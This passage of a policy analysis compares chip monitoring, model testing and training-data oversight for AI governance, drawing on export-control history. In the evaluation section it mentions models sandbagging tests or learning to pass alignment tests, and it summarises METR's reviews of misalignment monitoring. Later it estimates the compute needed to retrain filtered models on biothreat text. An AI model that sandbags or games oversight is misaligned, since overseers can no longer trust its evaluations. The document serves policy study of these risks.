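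The government did recover some computers. A Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer that ended up at an institute in Changsha with apparent military ties. American officials alerted Sun, which got it back in November 1997. IBM's Russian business paid an $8.5 million fine for supplying a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Russia moved the laboratory's 16 IBM computers to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiations. Officials could take back a known machine when they had enough influence over the seller or the buyer, but routinely checking hundreds of machines was much harder.

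### Linking ordinary computers

The rules rated each computer separately, so a buyer could link several legal machines into one that would have needed a licence. In April 1998, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory built a cluster from 70 standard processors in four days. It cost $150,000 and ran at 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian limit for China at the time. By 2000, such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO called the export control system ineffective for this reason.

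A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer because it was harder to run than to build, and some problems did not divide well among many processors. Experts who met in 1997 thought a hostile state would need several years to write the software for a large cluster, by which time the best computers would be about ten times as fast.

AI developers have already done the equivalent work, since they train every large model on a cluster. An export rule that rates individual chips therefore has the weakness GAO found. By the export rules' performance score, about 190,000 of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips can do as much arithmetic as the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. A register that adds up each owner's chips would avoid this problem, but would still miss an owner who used several names.

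### Machine tools that stop when moved

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal precisely enough for both car engines and missile parts. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine sold milling machines to the Soviet Union for making quieter submarine propellers, and disguised the machines' capabilities in its export paperwork. Japanese manufacturers now also guard against the risk that an honest buyer will later resell a machine.

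Yamazaki Mazak had begun fitting a detector to every new machine by December 2007, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). If somebody moves the machine, it will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak. DMG MORI, another large manufacturer, uses GPS-based detectors on all its machines. DMG MORI's *Export Control* says they are meant to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that excessive vibration can also stop a machine.

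A machine tool with a relocation detector stops working when it is moved and can't restart until its manufacturer approves. A smuggler therefore has to defeat the detector or deceive the manufacturer. This is an advantage over location pings for AI chips, because a chip can keep working after it stops responding to them.

Mazak's American president admitted that detectors might make some customers reluctant to buy, but manufacturers were still selling machines with them 17 years later. There is much less public evidence about how many illegal resales the detectors have prevented. Since 2022, researchers have found many Japanese and German machine tools in Russian arms factories, but this does not show that the detectors failed, because Russia had bought many of the machines legally before the war.

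The detectors would not have stopped Toshiba Machine, because the company's machines went where it meant to send them. They also do not show whether a machine that stays in its declared factory is making engine parts or missile parts. A location check on an AI chip has the same limits.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker may have to try. For much of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules and generally limited mass-market products sold to foreign customers to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for intelligence agencies to try them all.

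In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the 40-bit key in the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

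The Clipper chip was an attempt to offer strong encryption while keeping access for the police. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a voluntary standard for secure telephones. It worked in four steps:

1. Each chip contained its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation.
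3. Each chip sent an extra block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its permanent key.
4. Agents with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and decode the call.

Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected to a system that depended on the government to protect everyone's keys. The National Security Agency had designed the encryption method and kept it secret, so outsiders could not check it freely. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American agents could decode, and criminals could use other encryption. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could keep the strong encryption without giving the government access, by replacing the extra block of data with a false one that the receiving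 chip would accept.

Few private customers bought Clipper telephones, and by 1996 the government had effectively given up on the chip. It then offered to ease export limits for companies that built other ways to recover keys into their products, but this offer also met strong resistance. Foreign developers were selling strong encryption without these restrictions. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government removed most of the export limits in January 2000.

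### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021, Nvidia began selling the RTX 3060, a gaming processor with software and firmware that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia wanted more of its processors to reach gamers and sold separate products to miners. The limiter failed, even though it was needed only until September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

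Nvidia's experience is a warning for anyone who wants firmware to detect and restrict a particular kind of computation on equipment that its owner controls. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia could not inspect gamers' computers, and an owner who removed the restriction risked little. Under Shavit's design, inspectors would check AI chips for signs of tampering.

### What separated the controls that lasted

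Machine tools improve slowly, so a detector can protect a valuable machine for many years. Computers improved so fast that by 1993 Cray could not find another buyer for the machine it had built for India. AI chips are closer to computers in this respect, but officials would have to move two limits in opposite directions. They would have to raise the speed at which a chip needs a licence as ordinary processors improve, or the rule would start to cover gaming computers. They would also have to lower the size of training run that needs oversight, because a given capability takes less and less compute to reach. One difference from the 1990s is that ordinary desktops have not caught up with data-centre AI chips as they did with early supercomputers.

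The supercomputer controls were strongest when the United States and Japan were the only major suppliers. A 1996 RAND study cited by the Cox Committee warned that buyers would choose untagged products unless every seller joined a tracking scheme. Encryption was the extreme case because a few capable programmers anywhere could write a substitute. AI chips are much harder to replace. India could buy the parts for its Param supercomputer on the open market, whereas Huawei struggles to get advanced chip dies and memory. Still, India responded to the controls by building its own machine, which is a reason to expect China to keep investing in its own chips.

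Export limits on supercomputers became expensive for American companies when the limits began to affect ordinary computers. The Cox Committee put licensed sales of high-performance computers to China and Hong Kong at about $86 million over six years, and the potential American share of China's market for personal computers and workstations at $1.8 billion a year. It suspected that the industry lobbied for higher limits because of this larger market. Nvidia's most tightly controlled chips are also its main commercial products, so the pressure to relax chip controls does not depend on ordinary computers reaching the controlled level of performance. A tracking requirement costs much less than a ban on sales, which is one reason the machine-tool detectors could last.

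**Trust in the device.** A machine tool's detector has a narrow purpose that the customer can understand, and a private company provides the code to restart the machine. The Clipper chip gave one government a way to listen to private conversations. A location ping is more like the detector, while a remote off-switch under government control raises some of the same fears as Clipper. Even the detector is an imperfect comparison for a restriction on AI chips, because a false alarm in a factory stops one machine, while a faulty update or a stolen signing key could stop thousands of chips in several countries at once.

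Weaknesses can also outlast the policy that created them. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak encryption designed for American export rules, and that attackers could force connections to use it. The US government had dropped most of those rules 15 years earlier. If governments require a restriction in AI chips, manufacturers will need a safe way to remove it from chips already in use.

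## Hardware monitoring compared with oversight of models and of data

Governments could oversee dual-use foundation models without monitoring chips, by requiring tests of finished models or setting rules for training data. Tests measure the danger more directly than chip counts do, because they show what a model can do, and data rules can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model. But officials can apply either only to models they know about.

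### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures whether a model can carry out a dangerous task or help somebody else to. The cheapest tests are written questions on subjects such as virology. Others give the model tools and a job to finish alone, for example breaking into a practice computer network. The most expensive tests measure people. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testers ask novices to simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and compare the results:

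uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The randomised trial with 153 novices was a test of this kind. Such trials need many participants to rule out a modest effect. With 75 people in each group and a success rate of one in ten, the 95% margin of error on the uplift is about ten percentage points either way, so a measured uplift of zero would be compatible with a model that nearly doubled a novice's chances of success.

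Some developers publish safety frameworks that link test results to decisions. As the Frontier Model Forum describes them, the developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, and explains when it will test for them and how the results will affect development or release. California requires large developers to publish a framework, but they still choose most of the tests and interpret the results.

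Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A tester might write poor instructions or allow too little compute, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trend in public models, whose research skills are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

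### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside audit can reduce reliance on a developer's own judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that the independent evaluator ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

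Anthropic published its next report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), in August. One part concerns misalignment, which means that a model has aims its developer did not intend. Its argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that security and monitoring would probably limit the harm if it had. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

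On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

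This agreement offers limited reassurance. If the models were safe mostly because they were not capable enough to do great harm, each stronger model removes some of the reason for confidence. METR's reviewers also saw only the internal version of the report, described their work as relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says the publication process did not change its conclusions.

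Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. With this access, METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

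Readers still cannot check most of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a fair reason for secrecy. Shavit's isolated clusters are meant to solve this problem by letting inspectors publish a verdict without the data behind it.

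Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators have enough to audit. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may just have learned to pass it in training. A claim about chips is easier to disprove. If an inspector finds 40,000 chips in a building registered for 30,000, the declaration is false, whereas two evaluators can reasonably disagree about the same misalignment report.

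### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on a property of the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what developers do harnesses intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He would track that progress with perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

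perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which gives a perplexity of about 2.1. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

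Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between a loss of 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would stay above the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

Such a limit could start to matter quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

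Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit does not become easier to avoid when better methods let a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is directionally much better than compute alone for this reason.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that a limit on loss has three drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them:

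- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning.
- A developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
- A cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The figures in his article support the first objection, since GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable.

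Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave untouched. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The last term, c, is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models as a whole. If the result carried over to the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if the cap led developers to put all their effort into later training.

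Comparisons between companies cause another problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 350, their losses per token are

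200 ÷ 250 = 0.80 and 200 ÷ 350 ≈ 0.57.

Dividing by characters instead gives both models 0.20. Ivanov made a similar correction, so this problem can be solved, but the companies would also have to use the same test text, and at present each uses its own private code.

It is harder to prevent developers from deliberately gaming a limit on perplexity. A model that gave no probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They consider the proposal good, but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

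Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also discusses placing outside evaluators inside companies. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) observes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders mentions outside checks. Without such checks, only the company itself would verify that it had kept its promise to stay within a loss limit.

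### Filtering dangerous data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A list of terms first flagged documents that might be dangerous, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute.

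The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Their resistance was more than ten times that of models given existing safeguards after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same year in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's accuracy on questions about these weapons by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, with little effect on useful skills.

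*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 follow-up by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, suggests that filtering may work better on large models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Those models were small by frontier standards, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

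Filtering does not stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Anyone with another copy of the removed text can also train a model on it, and the 300 million tokens in the attack would take up little more than a gigabyte.

Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A model can be useful to a chemist without detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming, because anyone who understands how software works already has some of the knowledge needed to find its flaws. Reinforcement learning makes filtering less effective still, since a model can learn techniques by trial and error that are not in its training text.

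### Reporting where data came from

Data provenance is the record of where a data set came from and who changed it. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under its template, developers list the largest sources and, for text collected from the web, name the top 10% of sites by volume. California has required a more general summary of training data since January 2026.

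These rules mainly serve copyright holders and consumers. A list of websites would not show whether a developer had removed particular virology papers, and an official reading the summary cannot directly check whether it is complete.

Existing records of training data are also poor. When Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text data sets for the *Data Provenance Initiative* in 2023, they found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% and gave the wrong one for over half. Developers could have recorded the licences correctly and had little reason to lie about them, so a government should expect worse records from someone hiding a weapons-related data set.

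### A secret training run

Consider a developer that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and tells nobody. It needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

Oversight of models does nothing at this stage, because evaluators cannot test a model they do not know exists. They can test it if the developer releases it, but may never get the chance if the developer keeps it for its own use. Outsiders know about Anthropic's strongest unreleased models only because the company chose to disclose them.

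Overseeing data works little better than overseeing models. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes, which fits on four large hard drives. Collecting it from the web leaves traces on the sites the developer visits, but thousands of harmless companies leave the same traces. The developer could instead download a public collection or copy somebody else's.

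The chips are much harder to hide. Somebody has to buy them, house them and supply them with about 37 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. A complete register would show who owned them, and inspectors could examine a random sample for evidence of training. The register would miss chips that were smuggled or made in China, so governments would have to rely on satellites, tips and intelligence to find those. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project.

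The location of a developer's chips would reveal nothing unusual if the developer were a well-known company hiding one training run among many in a registered data centre. Workload checks might expose the run. An evaluator with an employee's access to the company's systems might also find it, but only at companies that let evaluators in. The six METR staff at Anthropic are better placed to notice an unexplained training job than anyone reading a national chip register.

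### An open-weight model on a few chips

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on dangerous material starts close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These figures depend on benchmark scores, so the gap in real attacks or laboratory work could be longer or shorter.

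The extra training needs very little compute. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, so the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took roughly

6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

One H100 could do that in under nine hours, for about $12 at Sastry and colleagues' low-end rental price. Training a trillion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take at most 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or a little over three days on 16 H100s. Sixteen chips don't have enough memory to update every weight in a model that large, but common shortcuts train a small add-on instead.

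No existing or proposed compute threshold is nearly this low. Even the special limit for biological models in President Biden's order, 10^23 operations, was more than 50 times higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a new developer only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. A rule strict enough to cover that attack would also apply to students, hospitals and small companies that adapt models every day.

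Evaluators can help only if they test a model before its release, and they have to test what it could do after further training as well as what it can do already. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. The test was sensible, but OpenAI ran it on a model that it wanted to release.

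Of the three approaches, only data filtering leaves a safeguard in a downloaded copy of the model. An attacker has to find the missing material and spend time and money putting it back. That could be a serious obstacle for a novice, but probably not for a state laboratory with its own experts and documents.

Hardware monitoring is not useful once a model's weights are public. It could help earlier, when the original developer trains the model, because that run may take thousands of chips. Governments can also learn from tests of closed models. If the best closed model shows a dangerous new ability in January, defenders might have until April, or until summer in cybersecurity, before an open-weight model has it too. Chip controls may lengthen that delay by making it harder for developers who are behind to train large models, but nobody has measured how much of the current delay is due to them.

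### The three approaches side by side

| | Hardware monitoring | Oversight of models | Oversight of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overseers see | Who has chips, where they are and, with workload checks, whether they have been training | What a model can do and how well its developer controls it | What a developer reports, or the files themselves if it shares them |
| When | From the factory onwards, before and during a run | Mostly after training, or earlier if evaluators work inside the company | Before training if inspectors see the files; otherwise usually after release |
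| Whose cooperation they need | Chipmakers, cloud companies, chip owners and other governments | The developer, except for models already on public release | The developer and its data suppliers |
| Cost in privacy | Low for locations, high for detailed workload records | Low for tests through an ordinary account, high for weights and internal records | High, because training data can include personal information and trade secrets |
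| What they miss | Unregistered chips, small adaptations and whether a model is dangerous | Undeclared models and abilities that tests fail to draw out | Hidden data sets and knowledge that users add later |

How much each method relies on the developer's cooperation matters most when the developer is dishonest. Model tests and data reports both start with something the developer hands over, while a chip register starts with the manufacturer, who has no part in the secret training run and may have no reason to conceal the sale. When a developer cooperates, however, officials would learn far more about the danger from a week of good capability tests than from a year of chip locations.

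### Where they depend on each other

Chip records can show which companies have carried out large training runs, but only tests of the resulting models can show whether they are dangerous. Without the records, a government's evaluators would be testing whichever models the companies chose to present.

An example shows how the records could lead to a test. A company with 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Suppose its declared training, experiments and service to customers add up to 1.1 × 10^27. The remaining 2 × 10^26 is enough for two undeclared runs of 10^26 FLOP. The chips may have been idle or the utilisation estimate may be wrong, but the gap gives officials a specific question to ask and a reason to look for another model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish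 how they allocate compute and let outside evaluators monitor the figures, which would make this comparison easier.

Tests can also improve the rules for chips, because without test results officials have to set compute thresholds by guesswork. If evaluators find that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gives real help with a weapon, regulators have evidence for a lower threshold. Finding that several larger models are harmless would give regulators a reason to reduce the paperwork for similar models.

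Data rules also depend on the hardware, though less obviously. If a model shows little knowledge of nerve agents when an evaluator tests it, that does not prove that the developer filtered the training data. The model might have the knowledge but not reveal it in testing, or the developer might have trained it to refuse. To confirm the filtering, inspectors would have to match the data to the run that produced the weights. Shavit's training transcript would let them do so by repeating parts of the run, if its proofs can be made secure against forgery. Until then, inspectors would largely have to take the developer's word that it removed dangerous data.
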